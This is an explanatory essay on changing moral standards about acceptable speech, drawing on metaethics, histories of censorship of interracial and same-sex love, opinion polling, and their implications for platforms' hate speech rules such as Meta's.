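# Changing moral standards about acceptable speech, and what they imply for platform content rules

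## What is in dispute and the terms it uses

Every society has rules about what people may decently say, and those rules change. In 1920 Mississippi made it a crime to publish arguments for marriage between Black and white people. Du Bois (1920) reprinted the act in *Mississippi*, published in the magazine *The Crisis*. Today Meta's *Hateful conduct* policy, which covers Facebook, Instagram and Threads, bans calls for racial segregation, and many other platforms also remove attacks on people for their race.

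People draw opposite lessons from the reversal. Some say that Mississippi's legislators were sure of their morals too, so no company should write its own moral convictions into lasting rules about speech. Others answer that the legislators were wrong, that racial hatred was as wrong in 1920 as it is now, and that an unjust speech rule in the past does not make a rule against such hatred suspect.

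The two rules differ in more than the views they restrict. The Mississippi act was a criminal law that punished arguments for a view about marriage and equality. Meta's rule is a company policy aimed at "direct attacks against people", and it leaves concepts and institutions open to criticism, with some exceptions. Taken alone, the reversal shows only that accepted morals changed and that rules about speech changed with them.

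### Three questions

The dispute mixes three questions. The historical question is how far accepted standards change, if they do, and records and surveys can answer it. Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that asks what moral claims are and whether they can be true, and the metaethical question here is whether there are moral truths apart from the standards people accept. The policy question is what a platform should forbid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) divides the subject in much the same way, into an empirical thesis that societies disagree deeply about morals, a metaethical thesis about moral truth, and a normative thesis about how to treat people one disagrees with.

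Suppose a landlord posts "No Catholics in this building" online, and surveys show that most people in the town approved of such notices in 1950 and that most condemn them now. Two residents, Ruth and Daniel, both accept these findings. Ruth thinks the notices were already wrong in 1950 and that her neighbours failed to see it. Daniel thinks they were acceptable by the standards of 1950 and are unacceptable by today's, and that there is no further question of which standards are right. Neither view determines what the platform should do. Ruth may want the post left up, because she thinks public replies will shame the landlord more than a deletion would, or because she distrusts companies as moral judges. Daniel may want it removed, because his town's present standards condemn it and he knows of no others to apply.

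According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on relativism, most philosophers think it is a mistake to expect relativists to favour tolerance, as many people do. The fact that people disagree does not determine how they should treat those who disagree with them. Nor can a relativist say that everyone ought to be tolerant, because relativists hold that no moral claim is true for everyone, and "people ought to be tolerant" may be false in some societies. Objectivists, meanwhile, can judge a society wrong without thinking that they may interfere with it.

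David Wong, a philosopher who defends a form of relativism, tried to argue from relativism to tolerance by adding the premise that people should not interfere with others unless they could justify the interference to them, supposing the others were rational and well informed. If no reasons are binding across moralities, such justifications will often fail, and the principle will require more tolerance. But the argument rests mostly on this ethical principle, and a relativist still has to ask whether it holds outside societies that already accept it. Wong (1998), in *Moral relativism*, separates the claim that there is no single true morality from the claim that it is wrong to judge or interfere with people who live by another one.

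### Moral truth and the possibility of error

A moral standard is a rule of right and wrong that a society or group accepts at a given time, whether or not the rule is correct. Moral change is a shift in the standards people accept, for better or worse. Moral progress is change for the better, so anyone who claims it needs some measure by which the later standards are better than the earlier ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) lists whether we can make sense of moral progress and backsliding among the things at stake in the debate about moral truth.

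Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone believes about them. A realist about slavery holds that it was wrong even in societies where nearly everybody accepted it. Dancy (2011) says in *Moral realism* that people cannot make an action right by agreeing that it is, just as they cannot make a bomb safe by agreeing that it is. Some philosophers use the term more broadly, for the view that moral claims are meant to state facts and that some of them do. The dispute about speech concerns the stronger version, because a moral truth that depended on opinion would change with opinion.

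Moral relativism is the view that moral claims are true or false only relative to the standards of a society or person. "Polygamy is wrong" may then be true relative to one society and false relative to another. This differs from the observation that circumstances matter. A moral realist can also say that the same insult is harmless among friends and dangerous in front of an armed crowd, since both judgments can be true for everyone.

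Whether a relativist can condemn the Mississippi act depends on whose standards count. On the more common version of relativism, people judge by their own standards, so a relativist today can condemn the act without hesitation. On the other version, the standards of the people being judged apply, which makes the legislators easier to defend. But Mississippi in 1920 had a great many Black citizens as well as white legislators, so applying "the standards of the society" requires choosing between the two groups' standards.

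Someone can reject realism without being a relativist. Non-cognitivists think moral claims express attitudes rather than report facts, and error theorists think moral claims are meant to report facts but never do. Others hold mixed views. The philosopher Philippa Foot thought it objectively true that the Nazi attempt to exterminate the Jews was wrong, but allowed that some other moral disagreements have no answer beyond the standards of a particular society.

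Fallibilism is the view that any belief, including a confident moral one, may be mistaken. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallibilism* states it in terms of justification, saying that no belief ever has support good enough to rule out all rational doubt. Fallibilism concerns the grounds for a belief, not what makes the belief true. For example, someone who believes that two and two make four only because an unreliable schoolteacher said so has a true belief on weak grounds. Fallibilists do not claim that people's beliefs are false, and most think people know a great deal.

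So a realist can be a fallibilist. Dancy lists the possibility of error among the claims a full-blown realist probably accepts. Even honest thinking about what to do doesn't guarantee the right answer. If anything, realism leaves more room for moral error than the view that a society's own standards make moral claims true. On that view, it is hard to see how a whole society could be mistaken about its most basic standards, though it could still get its facts wrong or apply its standards inconsistently.

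Fallibilism applies to beliefs on every side, including the belief that racial hatred is wrong and the belief that platforms should stay out of moral questions. Being able to doubt a belief does not oblige anyone to act on the doubt. A person who admits that she might be wrong about racial hatred still has to decide how likely that is and what would be lost by acting on the doubt.

### Hate speech and incitement

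Hate speech is speech that attacks or degrades people because of a group trait such as race, religion or sexual orientation. Definitions vary between laws and between platforms. The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* gives a broad working definition that includes pejorative or discriminatory language about people because of who they are, and states that international human rights law has no universal definition.

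The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hate Speech* reports four ways to define hate speech, taken from the legal scholar Robert Post: by the harm it does, the ideas it conveys, the kind of words it uses, or its connection to the dignity of its targets. These definitions can classify the same sentence differently. "Arabs out of France" contains no slur, so a definition by words excludes it. A definition by ideas can include it, but then seems to include the milder sentence that only French nationals should live in France, which some people find odious and others do not. A definition by words is also too broad in one respect, because it includes slurs that members of the targeted group have reclaimed.

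Incitement is a narrower category, covering speech that urges others to violence, discrimination or hostility in circumstances where they may act on it. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, obliges states to prohibit advocacy of "national, racial or religious hatred" that amounts to incitement, a list that does not include sexual orientation. The Rabat Plan of Action, which experts adopted at a UN meeting in Morocco in 2012, gives courts a six-part test for deciding whether such speech is a crime. The plan appears in *Informe de la Alta Comisionada de las Naciones Unidas para los Derechos* (2013), a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR). Courts should weigh the social and political context, the speaker's standing with the audience, the intent, the content and form of the speech, its reach, and the likelihood that it will lead to action, including how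 soon. The speaker must have been more than careless, and there must have been a reasonable probability that the speech would succeed in inciting action, even if nobody acted on it.

A man who tells three friends in a bar that a minority group are vermin has engaged in hate speech. A militia leader who broadcasts the same sentence during a week of riots, and urges listeners to burn the group's shops, has very probably committed incitement.

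Incitement, especially to violence, seems to depend less on changing moral standards, because the chance that a broadcast will set off an attack is largely a matter of fact. Applying a definition that also covers incitement to "discrimination" and "hostility" takes more moral judgment. A Mississippi court in 1920, for example, is unlikely to have classed segregation as discrimination.

### Judging speech wrong and removing it

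The fact that a post is morally wrong does not by itself entitle anyone to take it down. The Rabat experts asked states to distinguish between speech that deserves criminal punishment, speech that may justify only a civil suit or an administrative penalty, and speech that calls for no sanction but still raises concern about tolerance and civility. Much offensive speech falls in the last group.

The philosopher Howard (2024), in *The Ethics of Social Media*, bases the case for removal by platforms on two duties that everybody has. People should rescue others from harm when the burden of doing so is reasonable, and they should not become complicit in wrongdoing by providing a space where others will foreseeably commit it. For example, a parking garage company that refuses to install lights shares the blame for assaults in its garage. On this account, a platform deletes a post to protect its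 likely victims, not to punish its author. The speech must therefore be harmful or dangerous as well as wrong, and the burden of acting must be reasonable. For speech that is harmful only in large quantities, such as climate change denial, Howard thinks it may be enough for a platform to stop promoting it.

Platforms also remove content that few people consider gravely immoral, such as the dull advertisements they delete every day as spam.

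Howard assumes that some speech, such as racist bullying, is wrongful, and says that readers who would list different kinds of speech can still accept his framework. His argument therefore concerns what platforms should do about wrongful speech once they have identified it. The sceptics doubt that platforms can trust their own judgment about which speech is wrongful.

### State bans and company rules

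A state can enforce a ban with police, courts and prisons, while a company's rule governs only its own service and its heaviest penalty is closing an account. Howard concludes that someone who opposes hate speech laws, on the ground that the power to jail people for their opinions is too dangerous to give any government, can consistently want platforms to remove hate speech. Most developed democracies have hate speech laws, with the United States the notable exception.

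Matthew Kramer, a philosopher whom Howard quotes, rejects this division of labour. He argues that the largest platforms have become public forums, and that whoever controls a public forum owes speakers the same neutrality as the state does. Howard replies that Facebook would then have to host pornography, and few people believe it should have to. He adds that newspapers serve public debate by choosing which views to print.

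The reply about pornography is a good objection to Kramer's principle as it stands. The comparison with newspapers is weaker, because a writer rejected by one newspaper can try another, while a user who loses an account on the dominant network may find no comparable audience elsewhere. Howard himself cites the legal scholar Evelyn Douek's remark that Facebook makes more decisions about speech in a day than the US Supreme Court has made in its history. A company rule is milder on each speaker than a criminal ban, but it can affect more speakers.

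A user in the European Union who thinks a post breaks national hate speech law can send Meta a legal removal request, separately from any complaint under the company's own policy.

### The parts of a content rule

A content rule is a platform's written rule on what users may post, together with its exceptions and the guidance for reviewers. Meta's policy on hateful conduct, as it stood in October 2026, is a useful example.

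Meta's policy defines hateful conduct as a direct attack on people on the basis of a protected characteristic. A protected characteristic is a group trait that a rule forbids using as the basis for an attack. Meta's list covers race, caste, ethnicity, national origin, religion, sex, gender identity, sexual orientation, disability and serious illness. Age counts only in combination with another trait on the list. Refugees and migrants are protected only from the most severe attacks.

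According to The Future of Free Speech (2023), Facebook first defined "attack" in August 2018, when it sorted attacks into three tiers of severity. It now uses two. Tier 1 includes slurs, Holocaust denial, and comparisons of people to insects or microbes. Tier 2 includes calls for segregation and insults to a group's intelligence or character.

The rules also have exceptions. Users may repeat a slur to condemn it or report on it, or apply it to themselves, if their intention is clear, and satire can also qualify. Other exceptions cover moral questions that are still in dispute. A user may argue on religious grounds that gay people should not hold teaching jobs, and may call people mentally ill because of their sexual orientation, although the same insult based on race would break the rule. Meta gives "political and religious discourse" as its reason for allowing the insult. In effect, the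 company treats race as a settled question, meaning one that a society considers closed and builds its laws on, and leaves parts of the argument about sexuality open.

Reviewers work from further guidance, some of it internal. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, has quoted one such instruction from the company's bullying rule, which tells moderators that "mocking" includes trying to joke about, laugh at or degrade someone. Small definitions like this determine much of what a rule means in practice. The last step is appeal. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* explains that users can contest most decisions and that the company restores posts it removed by mistake. These appeals correct misapplied rules, but they don't help a user who thinks the rule itself is wrong.

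### The main positions

A fixed content standard is a rule meant to apply even if prevailing moral opinion changes. Those who argue from moral change say platforms should not enforce such standards, because past majorities confidently suppressed speech that later generations came to value. Their opponents say hate and incitement are objectively wrong, so a rule against them can stand even if opinion changes.

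Between these positions, some people want platforms to enforce the answers to settled moral questions and leave open questions to debate. Others set aside moral truth and ask whether removing speech or debating it openly does more to reduce prejudice and violence. Still others would fix some parts of a rule, such as a ban on incitement to violence, and leave other parts open to revision, such as the examples of what counts as an insult.

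## What was once condemned: interracial marriage and love between queer people

People on every side of this dispute appeal to the histories of marriage between Black and white people and of love between people of the same sex. A large majority once condemned both on moral grounds, and lawmakers and officials limited what anyone could say or show in their favour. Opinion has since moved further on one than on the other, and in only one case has it kept moving in the same direction.

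### Marriage between Black and white people

In 1865, months after the Civil War ended, Mississippi made it a felony, punishable by life in prison, for a Black person to marry a white person. Facing History's *Mississippi Miscegenation Laws* lists later versions that defined a Black person as anyone with one-eighth "Negro blood" and extended the ban to people of Asian descent. ("Miscegenation" was the usual word for marriage or sex across racial lines.) In *Jim Crow Guide*, a sardonic handbook to segregation, Kennedy (1959) counted 29 states that banned such marriages, some with prison terms of up to ten years.

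The 1920 act went further by punishing mere argument. It applied to anyone who printed or circulated written matter "urging or presenting for public acceptance or general information" arguments for intermarriage or for "social equality", the phrase white Southerners used for Black and white people mixing on equal terms. The maximum penalty was a fine of $500, six months in prison, or both. The words "general information" seem to cover even a writer who set out the case for intermarriage without endorsing it.

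Within a month E. R. Franklin, a Black minister and an agent for *The Crisis*, was in trouble for circulating the magazine. On April 18 he gave one or two passengers on a train copies of an issue with an article about Black soldiers in France. As Du Bois tells it, a mob met Franklin at the station in Tchula and beat him, and he spent the night hiding in a swamp. When he asked the local justice of the peace for protection, the justice sentenced him, without a trial, to a $400 fine and five months on the chain gang. Du Bois edited the magazine and was hardly neutral, but he also printed the telegrams that state officials sent in reply. The acting lieutenant-governor called the sentence mild. The governor wrote that advocating intermarriage "should be condemned by both races alike".

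Mississippi kept the speech ban for decades. The state code of 1942 still punished advocating intermarriage with a fine and six months in jail, and Kennedy quoted the provision in 1959 as current law. He reported a similar law in Indiana but quoted only Mississippi's. Elsewhere, politicians pressured entertainers. Herman Talmadge, as governor of Georgia, threatened to ban a television show because a vocal quartet of two white and two Black veterans shared the stage with white women. After the musical *South Pacific* played in Atlanta, two Georgia legislators announced a bill against shows with a philosophy "inspired by Moscow". One said the South had "pure blood lines" and meant to keep them.

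Defenders of the bans also gave religious reasons. In June 1958 Mildred Jeter, a Black woman, and Richard Loving, a white man, married in Washington, D.C., and went home to Virginia, where a grand jury indicted them. They pleaded guilty the following January. Judge Leon Bazile sentenced them to a year in jail and suspended the sentence for 25 years on condition that they leave the state. Bazile wrote that God had placed the races on separate continents, and that the separation "shows that he did not intend for the races to mix". The U.S. Supreme Court quoted this reasoning when it overturned their convictions in *Loving v. Virginia* (1967).

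Chief Justice Earl Warren's opinion suggests that Bazile wrote this at the sentencing. Milestone Documents' *Loving v. Virginia* corrects the date to 1965, when the Lovings were trying to have their convictions set aside, and the Library of Virginia gives the day as January 22. Congress had passed the Civil Rights Act six months earlier.

Virginia's highest court had offered secular reasons, holding in *Naim v. Naim* (1955) that the state could act to prevent "a mongrel breed of citizens" and "the obliteration of racial pride". The state's lawyers made more careful arguments before the Supreme Court. They said that the law treated the races equally because it punished the white and the Black partner alike, and that the scientific evidence on interracial marriage was in doubt, so the Court should defer to the legislature. The second argument used uncertainty to defend a ban, whereas people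 in the dispute about platforms more often use it to oppose bans.

The justices unanimously rejected both arguments. They pointed out that Virginia forbade only interracial marriages that involved a white person, which made the laws "measures designed to maintain White Supremacy". The law's definition of a white person supports that reading. It required no trace of non-white ancestry, but made an exception for people who were up to one-sixteenth American Indian. According to a state official's tract that the Court quoted, the exception existed so that descendants of Pocahontas could count as white.

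The number of states that banned interracial marriage had fallen to sixteen by 1967, when the Supreme Court struck down the remaining bans, so legislatures had begun to abandon these laws before the Court ruled.

### What Americans thought of it

Six days after Bazile's ruling, the polling company Gallup began asking Americans about laws that made marriage between Black and white people a crime. It found that 48% approved of such laws and 46% disapproved (Gallup, 2017). Among white Southerners, 72% approved.

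Gallup's longer series asks whether people approve of the marriages themselves, and the answers were far more hostile than in the 1965 poll. Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* (2021) reports that approval was 4% in 1958 and 20% in 1968. In 1968, 72% of Americans disapproved of marriages between whites and nonwhites, while three years earlier only 48% had wanted to make marriage between Black and white people a crime. The polls used different wording in different years, so the comparison is rough, but the wide gap suggests that many people disapproved of interracial marriage without wanting the police to arrest the couples. The 4% figure is therefore not evidence that nearly everyone wanted a ban.

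Approval then rose slowly, to 36% in 1978, 64% in 1997 (the first time Gallup found a majority) and 94% in 2021. The Supreme Court was therefore about thirty years ahead of most Americans. Differences between groups have almost disappeared. In 1991, only 27% of people aged 50 or over and 33% of Southerners approved. By 2021, 91% and 93% did.

Americans in the 1960s also disagreed along racial lines, which the averages don't show. In 1968, 56% of non-white Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people, against 17% of white Americans. People now call the white majority's standard the moral standard of the time. Some other Western countries did not share it. In Gallup's 1968 international poll, only 21% of Swedes, 23% of the Dutch and 25% of the French disapproved of marriage between whites and nonwhites. Opponents outnumbered supporters in Austria, Canada, West Germany, Norway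 and Great Britain, though by far less than in the United States. Anyone who excuses the American view as the view of its time has to explain why so few people in Sweden and France held it.

### Hollywood's code

The closest historical parallel to a platform's content rules is probably the Motion Picture Production Code, a private industry code that an association of American film producers adopted in 1930. The text in History Matters' *Complete Nudity Is Never Permitted* forbids "miscegenation", defined as sex between white and Black people, and "sex perversion or any inference to it", which in practice covered homosexuality. The reason given at the top of the document was that no picture should "lower the moral standards of those who see it", and films were to present "correct standards of life".

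The industry described compliance with the Production Code as voluntary. *The Production Code of the Motion Picture Industry (1930-1967)*, a website that collates the Code's successive versions, reproduces a foreword from the 1940s which says that all the major companies and 99% of the others worked with the office that applied the Code, and that American cinemas had more than 85 million admissions a week. In theory, a film-maker could show a Black woman and a white man in love, but the film would have struggled to reach an audience.

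Many people would still defend some of the Code's other rules. From 1930 it forbade films to ridicule any religious faith. In November 1939 the industry added a list of ethnic slurs, including those for Black, Chinese, Italian and Jewish people, and told producers to leave them out because audiences found them offensive. A separate list of vulgar words included "fairy" and "pansy". The people who kept interracial couples off the screen also kept racial insults off it, and they defended both decisions on grounds of decency. It would be a mistake to reject the ban on slurs because the same people banned interracial couples, or to trust all the rules because some have aged well.

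The film industry dropped its ban on depicting miscegenation in December 1956. Gallup found 4% approval of interracial marriage about a year and a half later, so the studios can't have been following a change in majority opinion. The ban on "sex perversion" lasted until October 1961, when the industry replaced it with a rule that films treat what the Code called sex aberrations with "restraint and care."

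### Crime and diagnosis

Sex between men was a crime in the United States and Britain for much of the twentieth century. Every American state had a sodomy law until 1962, when Illinois's repeal took effect. Parliament legalised private sex between men over 21 in England and Wales in 1967. Thirteen American states still had sodomy laws in 2003, when the Supreme Court struck them down in *Lawrence v. Texas*. *The Dynamic Relationship Between Freedom of Speech and Equality* (Zick, 2017) recounts police raids on gay bars and bathhouses in the 1950s and 1960s.

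The best-known defence of these laws came from the British judge Patrick Devlin. He held that a society may fall apart if it lets people do what most of its members believe is immoral, as the legal scholar Ball summarises in *Obscenity, Morality, and the First Amendment*. Ball notes that Pennsylvania judges made essentially the same argument in 1815, when they upheld the convictions of men who charged visitors to see an obscene painting. One of them wrote that courts ought to be "the schools of morals". On this reasoning, moral condemnation was enough to justify the laws, and nobody had to show that gay couples harmed anyone in particular.

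Psychiatrists gave a medical reason for condemning homosexuality. The American Psychiatric Association's first diagnostic manual, published in 1952, classed it as a mental disorder, among the "sociopathic" disturbances of personality. In 1957 the psychologist Evelyn Hooker reported that expert judges could not tell gay men from heterosexual men by their personality test results. Her sample was small, but the finding undercut the idea that homosexuality was an illness in itself. After several years of protests, in which the activist Frank Kameny was prominent, the association's trustees voted in December 1973 to remove the diagnosis. Some members objected and forced a ballot in 1974, and 58% of those who voted upheld the decision. A narrower diagnosis, for people distressed by their own homosexuality, stayed in the manual until 1987. The World Health Organization removed homosexuality from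 its classification of diseases in 1990.

Critics have used the ballot, an odd way to settle a medical question, to argue that the association gave in to political pressure. The pressure was real, but the original diagnosis also owed a great deal to moral opinion, and the research of the period gave it little support. Part of what changed was a belief about facts. The same is true of interracial marriage, where defenders of the bans made claims about heredity that nobody could substantiate.

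### *ONE* and the Los Angeles postmaster

In the United States, obscenity law was the main limit on gay publications. The Comstock Act of 1873 made it a federal crime to mail obscene material and let the Post Office refuse to carry it. In 1954 the Los Angeles postmaster, Otto Olesen, refused to mail the October issue of *ONE*, a monthly subtitled "The Homosexual Magazine". That issue's cover story was about government censorship (Sincere, 2014, *Cato Institute panel discusses obscure but pivotal gay civil rights case*).

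The publisher sued and lost twice. In *One v. K Olesen* (1957), the Ninth Circuit appeals court found three items unlawful. One was a rude poem about British peers and public toilets, and another told readers where to find a Swiss gay magazine. The third was a short story, "Sappho Remembered", in which a young woman gives up the chance to marry her childhood sweetheart to live with another woman. The judges called it "cheap pornography calculated to promote lesbianism" and, judging by their summary, objected largely to its ending. They contrasted such stories with the "scientific, historical and critical" treatment of homosexuality that the magazine promised its readers.

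The judges acknowledged that morals are "not static like the everlasting hills" and that the public of 1957 accepted much that would have offended the previous generation. They concluded that a court must define obscenity by "today's moral dictionary". They then applied the majority's standards, writing that "[s]ocial standards are fixed by and for the great majority". They gave no weight to a minority's different standards because they considered them lower.

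These judges knew that moral standards change, but this did not make them more cautious about censorship, as one might expect. They concluded that if standards change and no higher standard exists, they could enforce only the current majority's standard, and they did. A judge who believed in fixed moral truths might have reached the same result, since many people in 1957 were sure that homosexuality was wrong in every age.

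On January 13, 1958, the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the judgment in a one-sentence ruling, *One, Incorporated, v. Olesen* (1958), that cited only *Roth v. United States*, decided the previous June. Under *Roth*, obscenity remained outside the protection of free speech, but courts had to ask whether the dominant theme of a work, taken as a whole, appealed to "prurient interest" to an average person applying contemporary community standards.

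The justices gave no reasons, so nobody can be sure what persuaded them, but they certainly weren't following public opinion. Ball thinks the decision was part of a longer trend in which courts stopped accepting the protection of public morality as a good enough reason for obscenity laws. He gives less weight to the possibility that the justices were becoming suspicious of speech restrictions in general, because the Court's boldest free-speech rulings came several years later. Four years after *ONE*, in *Manual Enterprises v. Day*, the Court also protected three magazines aimed at gay readers that contained pictures of nearly naked men. Gay writers and publishers could now put their case to the public through the mail, though sodomy remained a crime in nearly every state.

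### Section 28

Thirty years later Britain, which had already legalised sex between men, restricted speech about homosexuality. Under Section 28 of the *Local Government Act 1988*, local authorities could not "intentionally promote homosexuality" or promote teaching in state schools of "the acceptability of homosexuality as a pretended family relationship". A further clause exempted work to treat disease or prevent its spread, which mattered during the AIDS crisis. The Open University's *Law as Injustice* describes Section 28 as the first law in a hundred years to reverse the trend towards greater recognition of gay men and lesbians.

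The law had public opinion behind it. Around that time three-quarters of the British population thought homosexuality "always or mostly wrong", according to PinkNews' *20 years ago today, the Tories celebrated ‘a victory for common sense’* (2020). Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, justified the law as a way to protect children. She complained at her party's conference in October 1987 that pupils who needed to learn "traditional moral values" were instead hearing that they had "an inalienable right to be gay". Yet she had been one of the few Conservative members of parliament to vote for legalisation in 1967, according to BuzzFeed News' *When Britain Banned Promoting Homosexuality*. Her positions are consistent if one thinks the state should leave gay people alone but discourage others from thinking well of them. Many Americans in the 1960s seem to have held a similar combination of views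 about interracial couples.

Section 28 was narrower than the Mississippi act. It bound councils, created no criminal offence, and left newspapers, publishers and private citizens free to say what they liked. Its reach within schools was less clear, because the text did not define promotion. An activist quoted by The National Archives calls it vague for that reason. A teacher who wanted to comfort a bullied gay pupil could not easily tell whether the law allowed it.

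The clause also mobilised its opponents. History of Parliament's *Section 28* (2026) reports that one march in April 1988 drew as many as 30,000 people, and that the campaign groups Stonewall and OutRage! formed in the following years. In February 2000 the House of Lords voted down an attempt to repeal the section. Scotland repealed it that June, and the rest of the United Kingdom followed on November 18, 2003, according to LGBT+ History Month's *Section 28* (2018).

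### Opinion on same-sex couples, and its recent fall

American opinion about same-sex couples changed faster than opinion about interracial marriage had. When Gallup first asked in 1996, 27% of Americans wanted the law to recognise same-sex marriages. Support rose to 42% in 2004 and reached a majority in 2011, so this time most of the public already agreed when the Supreme Court made same-sex marriage legal nationwide in 2015. Support peaked at 71% in 2022 and 2023. The share of Americans who found gay and lesbian relations morally acceptable rose similarly, from 40% in 2001 to 71% in 2022.

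Both figures have since fallen. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) reports that in May 2026 support for same-sex marriage was 65% and moral acceptance was 62%, the lowest since 2016. Most of the decline comes from Republicans, whose moral acceptance dropped from 56% in 2022 to 35%. Figures in this report and Gallup's *Record Party Divide 10 Years After Same-Sex Marriage Ruling* (2025) show that their support for same-sex marriage also fell.

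| Support for legal same-sex marriage | 2022 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All US adults | 71% | 68% | 65% |
| Republicans | 55% | 41% | 37% |
| Independents | 73% | 76% | 67% |
| Democrats | 87% | 88% | 87% |

*Support for same-sex marriage hits lowest point in years* (Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux, 2026) reports a survey of 1,001 adults with a margin of error of four points either way. A drop of three points in a single year could therefore be noise, and the nine-point fall among independents between 2025 and 2026 comes from a much smaller group, so it may not last. The longer decline is harder to dismiss, because support for same-sex marriage has fallen in each of the last three surveys and the drop among Republicans is far too big to be chance. Moral acceptance among all adults fell mostly in one step, from 71% to 64% between 2022 and 2023, and has stayed near the lower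 level.

The decline is small next to the earlier rise. A 65% majority is more than twice the 1996 share, and Republican opinion on the morality of same-sex relations has returned roughly to its 2005–2014 level. Some Americans also continue to separate morality from law. In 2025, a third of weekly attenders of religious services supported legal same-sex marriage, though only 24% found same-sex relations morally acceptable. Opinion on changing one's gender never became favourable. In 2021, when Gallup first asked, 46% of Americans thought it morally acceptable, and 38% think so now.

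Politicians have noticed the shift in opinion on same-sex marriage. Lawmakers in at least 11 states have introduced measures calling for a ban, most of which did not advance. Idaho's House passed a resolution asking the Supreme Court to overturn its 2015 decision legalizing these marriages. In 2025 the Court declined to hear an appeal asking it to do so, and same-sex marriage remains legal nationwide. Gallup has found no comparable reversal in support for interracial marriage.

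### New laws against "promotion"

Several governments outside the United States have passed laws that resemble Section 28, some of which go well beyond it. In 2013 Russia banned "propaganda of non-traditional sexual relations" aimed at minors. In December 2022 it extended the ban to audiences of every age, so that it also covered books, films, advertising and online posts written for adults. A year later the country's Supreme Court declared what it called the international LGBT movement extremist, although no such organisation exists. The ruling exposed gay rights activists to prison.

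In 2021 Hungary's parliament banned showing minors content that depicts or promotes homosexuality or a change of gender. In 2023 the authorities fined a bookseller for displaying a book about a teenage romance between two boys without sealed wrapping. The European Commission took Hungary to the European Union's Court of Justice over the law. In 2025 parliament let the police ban public events that violate the 2021 law. The measure was aimed at the annual Pride march in Budapest, but a very large crowd marched anyway.

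Kyrgyzstan restricted such content for minors in 2023. In 2024, Georgia passed a wider law and Bulgaria banned "propaganda" for non-traditional sexual orientation in its schools. Uganda's Anti-Homosexuality Act of 2023 punishes promoting homosexuality with up to twenty years in prison, compared with a maximum of six months under the Mississippi act of 1920.

The lawmakers behind most of these measures say, as Thatcher did, that they are protecting children and the family. The laws also use similar terms. Mississippi punished arguments "in favor", Britain forbade councils to "promote", and Russia punishes "propaganda", so each law restricts favourable speech but not hostile speech. A company may now have users under all these laws at once. In October 2022 a Moscow court fined TikTok three million roubles for failing to delete videos with gay themes, which users in London or Amsterdam could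 legally post.

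## How public judgments of acceptable speech have moved

The speech that governments punish can differ a good deal from the speech their citizens would forbid. The longest record of public opinion about acceptable speech comes from the United States. Since the 1970s, Americans have become far more willing to let gay people, communists and opponents of religion speak in public, but their willingness to let racists speak hardly changed for about four decades and then fell.

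### The General Social Survey

NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, has run the General Social Survey since 1972. Every year or two it puts many of the same questions to a new random sample of American adults. The questions about speech copy a survey that the sociologist Samuel Stouffer ran in 1954, during the Red Scare. At that time, 28% of Americans would have let a communist make a speech in their community and 38% would have let an opponent of religion do so, according to James Davis's *On the Seemingly Relentless Progress in Americans' Support for Free Expression 1972-2006*.

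In 1973 the survey added "a man who admits he is a homosexual" to its list of speakers. Three years later it added two from the right, one who wants the military to run the country without elections and one who believes Black people are genetically inferior. Respondents say whether each speaker should be allowed to give a speech or teach in a college, and whether the public library should keep a book he wrote. Downey (2023) points out in *The Remarkable Decline of Homophobia* that the "admits" wording goes back to about 1970, when a man might still be said to "admit" to being gay.

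The share of respondents who would have let the gay man speak rose from 65% in 1974 to 83% in 2006. In 2021, 95% said yes to a reworded question about "a gay person". Tolerance of the opponent of religion rose from 63% in 1974 to 78% in 2006, and of the militarist from 58% in 1984 to 67% in 2006. The counts for the communist, in the General Social Survey's *spkcom* table, start in 1972, when 54% would have let him speak. The counts for the racist, in the survey's *spkrac* table, start in 1976.

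| Would let him speak | 1976 | 1990 | 2006 | 2018 | 2021 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Communist | 56% | 66% | 68% | 70% | 73% | 66% |
| Racist | 62% | 64% | 63% | 58% | 49% | 49% |

In 1976 Americans were slightly more willing to let a racist speak than a communist, but by 2024 they were 17 percentage points less willing. The percentages in the table are unweighted and include only respondents who answered yes or no.

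The share of people who would let the racist speak fell sharply in 2021, when the pandemic moved most of the survey from face-to-face interviews to the web. The drop is probably real, though its exact size is uncertain. A change in method can produce a false shift, but the share who would let the communist speak rose that year, so the web format did not lower every answer. The share who would let the racist speak was also still 49% three years later. The response rate has fallen too, from 80% to 60% over the survey's first decades, according to Hout, and to 44.6% in 2024, according to NORC's *GSS 2024 AmeriSpeak Oversample*.

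### Who became less tolerant of racist speech

The most detailed study of the change is Chong, Citrin and Levy's *The Realignment of Political Tolerance in the United States* (2022). They studied political tolerance, the willingness to let people speak even when one finds their views wrong or offensive. They averaged each person's answers about the speech, the teaching post and the library book into a score from 0 (would forbid all three) to 1 (would allow all three), then separated the effect of the year people answered from the effect of the year they were born.

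Tolerance of racists, militarists and "leftists" (communists and opponents of religion combined) rose together until about 1990. Tolerance of racists then stopped rising, and by 2018 it was 0.17 below tolerance of militarists and 0.20 below tolerance of leftists. Nearly all the change was between generations. From people born around 1900 up to the baby boomers, each cohort was more tolerant of all three than the one before. Tolerance of militarists and leftists kept rising in later cohorts, but tolerance of racists slipped a little among the boomers and fell steeply from Generation X on. College graduates born before the baby boom were about 0.20 more tolerant of racists than other people their age, but among millennials and younger people, graduates are no more tolerant of racists than non-graduates.

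For decades liberals had been more tolerant than conservatives of every kind of speaker, including racists. By the 2018 General Social Survey, their lead in tolerating racist speech had shrunk and was no longer statistically significant. The reversal is much clearer in an experiment that Chong and colleagues ran on a national sample in February 2021. They randomly assigned each person questions about one of three kinds of speech. A question about a newspaper advertisement, for example, described a group that wanted to restore white colonial rule in Africa, one that wanted war with another country, or one that wanted to help America's enemies.

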